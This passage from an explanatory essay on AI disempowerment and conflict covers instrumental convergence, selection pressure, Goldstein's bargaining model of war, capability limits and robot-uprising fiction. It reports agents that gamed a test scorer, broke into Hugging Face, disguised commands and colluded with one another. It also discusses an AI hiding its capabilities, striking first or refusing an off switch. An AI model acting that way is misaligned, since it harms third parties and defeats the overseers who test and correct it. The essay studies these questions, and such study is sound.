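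Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruined every community that held it would tend to die out with them, which roughly limited the harm a successful belief could do. If AI systems write, select and read most of what circulates, ideas may spread because they suit machines, and that limit would no longer apply. An early, harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

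Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would need its citizens much less, as some oil-rich governments already do. Weakness in one system then spreads to the others. The state could support people who had lost their wages, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. AI companies could also use their profits to lobby against laws that restrained them.

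The best historical evidence for this account comes from oil states, and it is mixed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic, though other political scientists disagree. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong. Pensioners are also a difficulty for the theory, because they do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians are careful not to offend them. Still, pensioners live among younger workers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and even oil states need some of their people. No country has ever been able to do without human labour, so there is no historical example of how a government would behave if it could.

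### Whether people would go along with it

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that hardly anyone in this story fights back and that all its feedback loops make matters worse. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots from 1830, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise better than weavers could. Countries' laws and politics also differ too much for AI to spread in the same way everywhere.

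Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which the expectation of extremely advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI development. Predictions of disempowerment could therefore help prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, and answer that companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. They also expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička still considers a smooth transition unlikely, but he concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

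The disagreement is largely about timing. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and the screenwriters won their limits on AI while the studios still needed people to write scripts. Early resistance can achieve a surprising amount. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the riots. Jedlička is probably right that the decline would not be smooth if people resist while they still have labour to withhold. If they wait until machines can do nearly everything, they may still have votes but will have little else to bargain with.

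### American figures from late 2026

If AI were already pushing people out of the American economy on a large scale, unemployment would probably be high, output per hour would be rising fast, and workers would be getting a falling share of income. Only the last is happening. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. That is low by historical standards, although hiring had stalled. Output per hour had grown 2.1% in a year, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That is about the average since the Second World War. If machines had taken over a tenth of working hours that year without loss of output, output per hour would have risen by about 11%.

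Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) that 2026 is on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. This fits the gradual account but is weak evidence for it, because the share was about 58% in 1970 and most of the decline came before AI could do much office work. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share at around 60%, but their measure also counts the work of the self-employed, so the difference between the two figures does not reflect a recent fall.

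Low unemployment and ordinary productivity growth don't refute the account either. In the model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise at first because the tasks that machines cannot yet do become more valuable. Wages collapse only when few such tasks are left, but before automation is complete. Supporters and critics of the theory would therefore both expect a healthy labour market at this stage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, which could rise long before unemployment did.

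### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over this power, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

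Amodei rejected this portrayal of his views. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

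Amodei's distinction makes sense if control comes in levels. A passenger in a self-driving car gives up the steering but still chooses the destination. Driving is life-critical, so somebody can consistently want AI to make life-critical decisions without wanting it to govern. The distinction is harder to apply in a government office. Drafting a budget, summarising the objections to it and choosing which objections the minister reads are all tasks. An AI that did all three would have made most of the decisions in the budget the minister signed, even though it had only completed tasks.

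## Whether a growing machine advantage would lead to conflict

The fifth premise is that if AI systems came to make most decisions, they would use their control against human wishes, and people would be unhappy with the results. The difference in pace does not establish this, since a machine can improve very quickly and still do exactly what its owner asks. People who defend the premise argue instead that machines would act against human wishes because of the means that almost any goal requires, or because of how competition changes the systems that take part in it.

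### Resources as a means to almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. He argued that unless its designers took special care, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and collect resources without regard for anyone's safety. These behaviors would follow from the goal without anyone programming them, because the robot can't win games while it is switched off, and more computing power would help it win more of them.

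Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* under the name instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their abilities and gaining resources. In one of his examples, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible uses the whole Earth as raw material, including people, though it has no hostility toward them.

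Hawking made the same point in 2015 while answering questions on Reddit. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who may flood an anthill without hating ants. This fills a gap in his warning from the year before, when he described people and machines competing but didn't say what for. They would compete for land, energy and materials, which machines could use for almost anything.

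A machine that finds resources useful will not necessarily seize them. Nearly everyone can use more money, but very few people rob banks, because robbery is risky and most people think it is wrong. A machine would take what people want to keep only if the gain exceeded the risk and nothing in its goals ruled it out. Greater capability lowers the risk, so the argument for expecting conflict gets stronger as the machines' advantage grows. Goals also differ in how many resources they require. A robot whose goal is to win tonight's game has little use for a second data centre, while one whose goal is to win as many games as possible can always use another.

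The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the idea of instrumental convergence in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that rational agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more options open, but he found no general bias towards acquiring resources. He concluded that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Companies, however, train agents to finish long, difficult jobs rather than choosing their goals at random, and money and access to computers usually help with such jobs. Gallow's result is a good answer to the claim that rationality alone leads to catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about the agents companies are building.

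### What competition selects

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could produce selfish machines even if no developer wanted them. He thinks natural selection applies to AI systems because developers try many versions, build new models from old ones and copy whatever succeeds. He expects companies and armies under pressure to prefer systems that get results with little supervision. Over time, he expects, the systems that spread most will be those good at gaining influence, including at people's expense.

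A small advantage is enough if selection has time to work. Suppose that a system willing to bend the rules starts with 1% of the market, and that each time customers replace their systems, its odds against honest rivals grow by 10%. It reaches half the market after n replacements, where

1.1ⁿ = 99

so n is about 48. If customers replace their systems every month, this takes four years. In a species with a generation of 25 years, the same change would take 1,200. The difference in pace does matter here, because it would leave people little time to notice a bad trend and reverse it.

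Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that selection need not favour selfishness. They compare AI with domestic animals. Dogs descend from wolves, but people chose to breed the tame ones. Similarly, developers with foresight decide which AI systems to copy, and their customers want obedient ones. Even Butler, who pictured machines as a rival race, thought that usefulness to people determined which machines survived. Boudry and Friederich do accept that if AI systems went feral, reproducing without human supervision, they could evolve as wild animals do and become very dangerous.

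Domestication is the better description of AI development today. But breeders can select only for traits they notice, and they sometimes get others they didn't want. People bred pugs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, a developer who keeps the models with the best test scores will also keep any that have learned to cheat undetected, so human selection favours obedience only as far as the tests can distinguish it from a good imitation.

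### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of what the agents were trying to do. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

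The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data, then submit the data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

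Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, published under the same title (2026), recounts that within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, so they had no need to steal the answers. However, they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained improperly. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The check they were trying to defeat did not exist, and METR understands that they could have handed in their answers at the start and received full marks.

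This resembles Omohundro's chess robot quite closely. The goal was trivial, yet the agents pursued it by entering another company's computers, collecting credentials and looking for ways to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the records, an agent had disguised commands as something else, mostly in small tests of the technique. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of those that had been on the message board for some hours still joined in. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, since their target was the scorer. As Hawking had predicted, the agents were dangerous because they were competent, not because they were malicious.

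Contrary to one of Omohundro's predictions, the agents did little to preserve themselves. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs early, to gather information for the others. An agent that pursued only its own score would not do this. A researcher pointed out to METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain the behavior. The behavior is also consistent with Omohundro's theory, because staying in operation is only a means to a goal, and losing one run out of a thousand does little harm if the rest continue the same project.

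The circumstances made bad behaviour more likely than in ordinary use. The test required hacking, many tasks had no honest solution, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards that would probably have blocked much of the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse.

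Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is much more worried by the incident. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." She fears that after another jump of this size, agents could keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, recruit newer models to it and gradually gain control of the company's research. The percentage is an impression, and these agents were trying to pass a test, not to take control of OpenAI. But the incident shows that existing systems can pursue aims their owners have forbidden, in large numbers and for days, so the fifth premise now has some support beyond thought experiments about chess robots and paperclips.

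### Why opponents usually make a deal

Conflicting aims do not have to lead to violence. Companies settle most lawsuits before trial, and most disputes between countries end without a war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks whether the usual reasons for peace would hold between people and AI. He considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, have goals that conflict with ours, and can reason about what an opponent will do.

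He uses the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Two sides, A and B, want the same pot of resources, worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the war destroys a share d of the pot. On average, fighting is worth

p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B

These add up to 1 − d, which is less than the whole pot, so some division always gives each side more than it expects from war. If their chances are equal and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, fighting is worth 0.4 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each side more than 0.4.

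The deal can fail if the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose that people and machines each put their own chance of winning at 0.7. Each side then expects 0.56 from fighting, and no division can satisfy both because their demands add up to 1.12, more than the whole. In general, no deal is possible when the two estimates add up to more than 1/(1 − d), which is 1.25 here, so the sides can still make peace if they are only somewhat overconfident.

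Goldstein thinks people and machines are likely to disagree seriously about who would win a war. They have no past wars to judge by, and a score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into a chance of military victory. People who regard AI as a mere tool may assume they cannot lose and so see no reason to bargain. The Hugging Face agents made the opposite kind of mistake on a small scale when they attacked a company because of a safeguard they had imagined.

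Machines would also have to act together to wage war. Goldstein argues that they would not need a government for this, only enough collective decision-making to compete with human states. The agents in July give some idea of how quickly that might develop. METR found that within days they had divided up the work, set up mailboxes, and made rules for pausing or vetoing projects. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. They did not always coordinate well. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about forty seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered.

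### How fast growth can cause a war

Two sides that agree about everything may still fight if their strength is changing. A power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning, and Goldstein argues that rapid AI progress could produce a very large one. His argument is especially relevant to Butler's and Hawking's because it starts from the difference in pace between machines and humans and does not require machines to be hostile.

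Suppose people and an AI bargain twice, each time over a pot worth 1. A war in the first round settles both rounds, and any war destroys a fifth of what is at stake. People have a 0.9 chance of winning a war in the first round. Such a war would be over a total of 2, of which 1.6 would survive, so fighting is worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 to people.

The value of peace depends on the second round. If the humans' chance of winning has dropped to 0.1 by then, the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting. It will not accept less, so the humans can keep at most 0.28. Even if the AI gives them the entire first pot, peace is worth no more than 1.28 to them, and fighting now is better. If their chance falls only to 0.6, the AI can demand just 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in the second round, and peace is worth up to 1.68.

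| | Chance falls from 0.9 to 0.1 | Chance falls from 0.9 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Peace, round one (at most) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Peace, round two (at most) | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Peace, total (at most) | 1.28 | 1.68 |

In the first case, the AI can expect only 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16 from war, so it would gladly promise people the first pot and 0.6 of the second. That would give people 1.6 and the AI 0.4, which is better for both than fighting. But when the second round comes, the AI can get 0.72 by fighting and only 0.4 by keeping its word. Even if the AI is sincere when it makes the promise, it cannot bind itself to keep it once it is stronger. No court can enforce the promise either, so people have no reason to believe it.

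An AI might be able to make credible promises more easily than a country can. People could try to train an AI to keep its promises and then inspect its internals to check that it will, but they can't inspect a foreign government this way to check that it will keep a treaty. However, nobody currently understands the inside of a large model well enough for such an inspection to be conclusive.

The model's prediction is sensitive to its numbers. If p₁ is the humans' chance of winning now and p₂ their chance later, they do better by fighting when

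2p₁(1 − d) > 2 − (1 − p₂)(1 − d)

With the other numbers unchanged, people fight only if their later chance drops below 0.3, if their present chance is above 0.8, and if war destroys less than about 26% of the prize. A real war would probably destroy far more than that, especially since, as Goldstein notes, data centres may be in cities. But if people could win by shutting down a few data centres before the machines were able to resist, little would be destroyed. People would therefore be the ones to attack, and they would be most tempted early, while they were still confident of winning with little destruction. Butler's call in 1863 to destroy every machine while it was still possible follows the same reasoning. An AI that foresaw such an attack would in turn have reason to strike first, or to hide how capable it was becoming.

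Goldstein gives historical examples of preventive attacks. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, and some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing strength. But the United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war, and it did not attack the Soviet Union in the four years when only America had the atomic bomb. Rising powers may also be content with how things are. The speed of the change seems to matter, because a declining country that has decades can look for allies or negotiate new terms. Fearon argued in 1996 that rational opponents may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift, and Goldstein considers sudden jumps in AI capability among the most dangerous shifts.

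Some disputes between people and an AI would be hard to settle by compromise, because any concession would change what each side could demand later. For example, an AI that agreed to an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and one that was allowed to improve itself a little would be stronger.

A war between people and machines might also be hard to limit. Human enemies often respect boundaries that both recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians, because each has something similar to lose. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no cities, territory or civilians that people could agree to spare in return for the safety of their own. One of his suggestions sounds eccentric but addresses this problem: give AI systems a physical state, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border that could help limit the fighting.

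### When one side is far stronger

The bargaining model applies only while both sides can seriously hurt each other. If the AI has a 99.9% chance of winning and war would destroy only a thousandth of what is at stake, fighting is worth about 99.8% of the stakes to it. A peaceful bargain is still possible in theory, but it would leave people with at most 0.2%, and the AI might not bother to negotiate. Goldstein compares this with people stepping on anthills. People don't bargain with ants because ants can't seriously hurt them.

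The weaker side's fate then depends almost entirely on what the stronger side wants, so the arguments about resources and selection matter again. People might do well even with a tiny share of resources. If machines could use the whole solar system, 0.2% of it would be ample for everyone alive. A machine that cared about people only slightly could give up that much, but an indifferent one would have no reason to. So while people are still ahead but expect to fall behind, the danger is that fear can start a war neither side wants, and once they are far behind, peace depends on the machines' goals.

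### Better measurement and legal rights

Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, more research into how models work, and war games that include AI. If the sides agree about who would win, they are less likely to fight out of overconfidence. But better measurement does not solve the problem of power shifts and could make it worse. In the worked example, people attack because they know exactly how their chance of winning will change.

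Peter Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein propose a different remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. A side that attacks an unsuspecting opponent gets 5,000 and the opponent gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Without law or trust, both attack and each gets 1,000.

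Trade can change this by making peace more valuable. Suppose it adds 300 a year to what each side gets from peace. After seven years, peace is worth 5,100, which is more than a successful surprise attack. Small contracts also let each side find out at little risk whether the other keeps its word, and a side that cheats loses all its future business. Trade would not guarantee peace, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking than by waiting. But peace would be stable if each side expected it from the other.

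Giving AI systems legal rights would probably help prevent conflict while each side had something the other wanted to buy. Even an AI that was better at everything could gain by paying people for some work and concentrating on what it did best. That gain could shrink if machines learned to do the work themselves for almost nothing, and trade would then give people weaker protection when they most needed it. The rights also carry a risk in peacetime. Kulveit and colleagues warned that people could gradually lose control of the economy as AI systems came to hold property and outbid them, and Salib and Goldstein's proposal would give AI systems the legal means to do both.

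### The dispute over capability limits

A cap on AI improvement would deal with the power shift directly. In the worked example, people would have no reason to attack now if they could be sure their later chance of winning would stay above 0.3.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly well-intentioned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They add that OpenAI paused training and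 evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety work, although this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether rivals were applying similar standards.

Their preferred yardstick, alongside other tests, is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. If the model gave probability qᵢ to each word or part of a word that actually came next, its loss is the average of −ln(qᵢ), and

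perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely words. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models, so perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. With that small drop, the models went from fluent conversation to major results in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki argues that the measure will stay informative once today's benchmarks become too easy, as earlier ones did.

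Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but he thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

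| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the measure depends on how a developer splits text into pieces and which text it tests on, so companies' figures are hard to compare.

Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on the first stage of training would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Agents trained by reinforcement learning with badly designed rewards can learn to chase scores instead of doing the task, and the Hugging Face attack is an extreme example. He would combine checks including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside companies. He also suggests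 a waiting period before a company uses a new model internally to develop its successor.

Kaplan's objection to using loss alone is convincing, but OpenAI proposed using loss with other evaluations, so the two companies disagree less than their exchange suggests. Neither measure shows people's chance of winning a conflict, which is what matters in the bargaining model. A waiting period may be more useful, because it slows the shift in power without requiring anyone to measure intelligence.

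Any limit also raises a commitment problem among people, since a company that stops at the threshold has to trust its rivals to stop there too. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's proposal did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Countries face the same problem, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common objection that China would take the lead if America slowed down. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American progress slowed, they would have less to learn from and would probably slow down too. On that estimate, American companies could adopt a limit before China agreed to one,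 though they would still need a way to check on each other.

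## How stories of machine uprisings treat the difference in pace

The people of Erewhon, the country in Butler's 1872 novel, adopt a far stricter limit on machines than any AI company has proposed. A professor convinces them that machines will supplant humanity, and they destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. They settle on that figure after several years of argument about a mangle popular with washerwomen, which the limit narrowly bans. Civil war follows and nearly ruins the country. When the narrator arrives centuries later, officials take away his watch and put it in a museum among broken engines. The Erewhonians do not have to measure intelligence, because their limit is based on dates. Mountains also cut them off from other countries, so they have little reason to worry about rivals who keep their machines.

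In most later stories, people fail to act in time. In some, machines outgrow people, as Butler, Turing and Hawking predicted. But in many famous stories the machines hardly improve, and the trouble comes from servants who resent their treatment, machines that follow orders too thoroughly, or people who have let machines do everything for them. Only the stories in which machines outgrow people depend on the difference in pace, although readers often treat all these stories as the same warning.

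### Machines that outgrow people

The Erewhonian professor's book grew out of Butler's 1863 letter. According to his preface in NZETC's *Erewhon*, that letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. The professor fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which [machines] are becoming something very different", rather than any existing machine. He reasons that conscious beings have existed for perhaps twenty million years, while machines have advanced greatly in just the last thousand, so nobody can say what machines will become if the world lasts another twenty million.

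Butler also answers the letter's main difficulty, that steam engines cannot breed. Taylor and Dorin explain that he now thinks of machines as reproducing collectively. A complicated machine is like a city, and other machines made almost all of its parts. People help machines reproduce as bees help flowers, and nobody denies that flowers reproduce. People keep helping because better machines are profitable, so the machines live like parasites on the human love of comfort. Laurence Manning made a joke of this in *The Call of the Mech-Men* (1933), whose alien robots are amused that people think themselves the masters while feeding, tending and improving their machines every year.

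In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata", published in *Weird Tales* in 1929, machines eventually design their own offspring without human helpers. Glenn (2010) summarises the story's three episodes in *Radium-Age Robots*. In the first, a scientist tells the British Association that machines will soon take over humanity's privileges. In the second, intelligent machines are everywhere and few people have children. In the third, one of the last people is drawing a picture, a job that still needs human imagination, and the machines condemn him to death for not finishing it properly. Wright compares people who admired the machines of the early twentieth century to an ape that pulls branches together for shelter and cannot foresee a cathedral.

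*The Last Evolution* (1932), by the American writer John W. Campbell, describes the difference in pace more directly than almost any other story. By the year 2538, machines do all the necessary work, and the human population has fallen from nearly ten billion to two million without any violence. Aliens then attack with a beam that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed. While people and machines discuss the aliens' defensive screen, one machine builds the same screen out of its own parts. The scientist Roal remarks that the machine has changed itself during a conversation, whereas man would need thousands of years to do so.

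The machines then pool their knowledge in a new machine, F-1, which takes a day to build. F-1 burns out its generators making F-2, a smaller and better machine. F-2 decides that its maker is not worth repairing and dissolves it. The aliens kill everyone on Earth except Roal and a colleague, but F-2 then creates a being of pure force that sends the aliens home.

The argument's first three premises all hold in this story, yet the machines never turn on people and instead fight for them and lose. Roal, who has watched his species die, even thinks this is for the best, because he believes man was always a parasite.

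The machines have more trouble with their own successors. F-2's first attempt at a being of force calls him inefficient and attacks him. He survives to try again only because he had first built a huge power plant under his own control, which is still stronger than the new being and destroys it. The second being is kind, and Campbell does not explain why. This brief episode is closer to the worries of today's AI researchers than the space battles around it are.

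*Second Variety* (Dick, 1953) is about weapons that can redesign themselves. The United States is losing a nuclear war to the Soviet Union when its technicians invent the claws, small robots that hunt people by their warmth. The first claws are slow, and the Russians shoot most of them. The technicians improve the designs, then leave the underground factories to run themselves because nobody dares to go near. Within about a year, the factories are making robots that look like people. One model looks like a wounded soldier and begs to be let in. Another, David, looks like a thin little boy with a teddy bear, and soldiers who take pity on him end up letting hundreds of identical Davids into their bunker.

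In Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety", American troops rely on a tab whose radiation disables the killer robots known as claws. The tab works against one design, but the factories move on to another, whose lead lining blocks the radiation. Vanderbilt University Libraries' exhibition note, *Second Variety*, describes the robots as exceeding their programmed limits. That is true of whom they kill, but as a surviving soldier points out, they are still doing what people designed them to do.

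Major Hendricks, the American officer at the centre of the story, wonders whether the robots are "the race to come after man". The young woman he trusts turns out to be one of them. As a crowd of her copies closes in on him, he takes some comfort in realising that the different varieties of robot have begun to make weapons to use against each other.

In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a novel by D. F. Jones, the American government gives a computer command of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian. The two computers begin by exchanging simple arithmetic, and within hours their mathematics is beyond anything people know. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until they restore it. Colossus improves very fast, but it could have done the same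 mathematics without ruling anyone if its makers had not given it the missiles and left themselves no way to shut it off.

*Her* (2013) is perhaps the purest example in popular film of machine and human abilities growing apart, because nobody uses the gap to gain power. Theodore, a lonely man, falls in love with Samantha, the AI operating system on his computer. She reads a whole book of baby names in a fraction of a second to choose her own. By the end she is talking to 8,316 other people at once and is in love with 641 of them. For her, talking with Theodore has become like reading a book whose words are drifting further apart. She and the other operating systems then leave, and people keep control of their world, though many have lost someone they depended on.

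### Servants who rebel

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Its robots are artificial people of flesh and blood, built to be cheap workers without feelings. They do not improve themselves. As Glenn recounts, an activist named Helena Glory persuades the factory's scientists to make some of them more human, and the robots rise up and exterminate humankind. They win because the factory has made so many of them and shipped them all over the world, not because they have become much cleverer than people.

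The robots, however, cannot make more robots without a secret formula that the factory's founder wrote down. The last people, besieged in the factory, plan to trade it for their lives, but Helena has burned it. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder who works with his hands as they do, and he cannot rediscover the formula. If control means being able to reach one's goals, the robots defeat humanity but still cannot control what matters most to them, making more robots. They gain a chance of survival at the end of the play, when two new robots fall in love and Alquist hopes they will have children.

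Taylor and Dorin found that Čapek was the only writer in their survey to consider at any length whether people might control how machines reproduce. Mary Shelley had used the idea in *Frankenstein* (1818), where Victor refuses to make his creature a mate for fear that they would breed a race of devils. Software has no equivalent of Čapek's secret formula, because anyone who has a copy can make another. The nearest equivalent today is the manufacture of advanced chips, which takes machinery and skills that few companies have.

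In *The Persistent Peril of the Artificial Slave* (2011), the literary scholar Kevin LaGrandeur traces such stories to long before robots. Aristotle imagined shuttles that would weave by themselves, so that masters would no longer need slaves. Renaissance writers imagined magical servants who were stronger than their masters. In all of these, LaGrandeur sees the problem that a servant powerful enough to be useful is also dangerous. Kanta Dihal, who studies AI in fiction, focuses on the injustice in "Enslaved Minds" (2020). She argues that stories of robot revolt draw on the history of slavery, because owners want machines with minds like people's and then refuse to treat them as people.

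Blaming a revolt on mistreatment gives the audience a reason to side with the robots. If mistreatment causes revolts, people can try to prevent them by treating machines better or by not giving them feelings. Neither would help if the cause were that machines improve faster than humans change, since a well-treated machine could improve just as fast.

The television series *Battlestar Galactica* combines the two causes. In the version that began in 2003, the Cylons are robot servants who rebelled against humanity, fought a war and withdrew under a truce. They improve during the truce, when nobody is watching, and return forty years later with models that look exactly like people. They almost wipe out humanity in a surprise attack. The old warship *Galactica* survives partly because its commander has refused to network its computers, so the Cylons cannot disable them. As the series continues,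 the human fleet and the Cylons are much more evenly matched, and the Cylons eventually fight a civil war.

### Machines that obey too well

The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) have benevolent instructions "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". These humanoids arrive in a small town and offer their services free, which ruins Underhill, a seller of ordinary robots. They then forbid anything that might hurt someone, including driving and cooking. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as they do. Their inventor, Sledge, regrets making them and tries to destroy the central brain that controls them, but fails. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful. Afraid that they will operate on him too, Underhill tells them he is happy.

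The humanoids do not need to improve for this to happen, because they are better than people at everything from the start and nobody can withdraw their order to protect. A less capable robot with the same order would be a nuisance, because it could not stop anyone from driving to work. The story is therefore mainly about capable machines with a goal that people cannot reset, and it is one of the few in which the machines' kindness makes their rule unbearable.

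In the film *I, Robot* (2004), which borrows its title and rules from Isaac Asimov's stories, the uprising results from a machine's growth. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics require a robot to prevent harm to people, to obey them unless this would cause harm, and to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two laws. VIKI, the central computer of a robot manufacturer, concludes that people's wars and pollution endanger humanity as a whole, so she uses the company's robots to impose a curfew. She explains that her understanding of the laws has evolved. The laws themselves are unchanged, and VIKI still follows them as she understands them, but as she has become more capable she has come to interpret them in a way their makers did not foresee.

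Asimov himself was less alarmed. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the computers that manage the world's economy quietly damage the careers of people who oppose them. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, works this out and approves, because she believes the computers know better than anyone what is good for humanity. Many readers today would find her approval more disturbing than VIKI's curfew.

### People who decline under machine care

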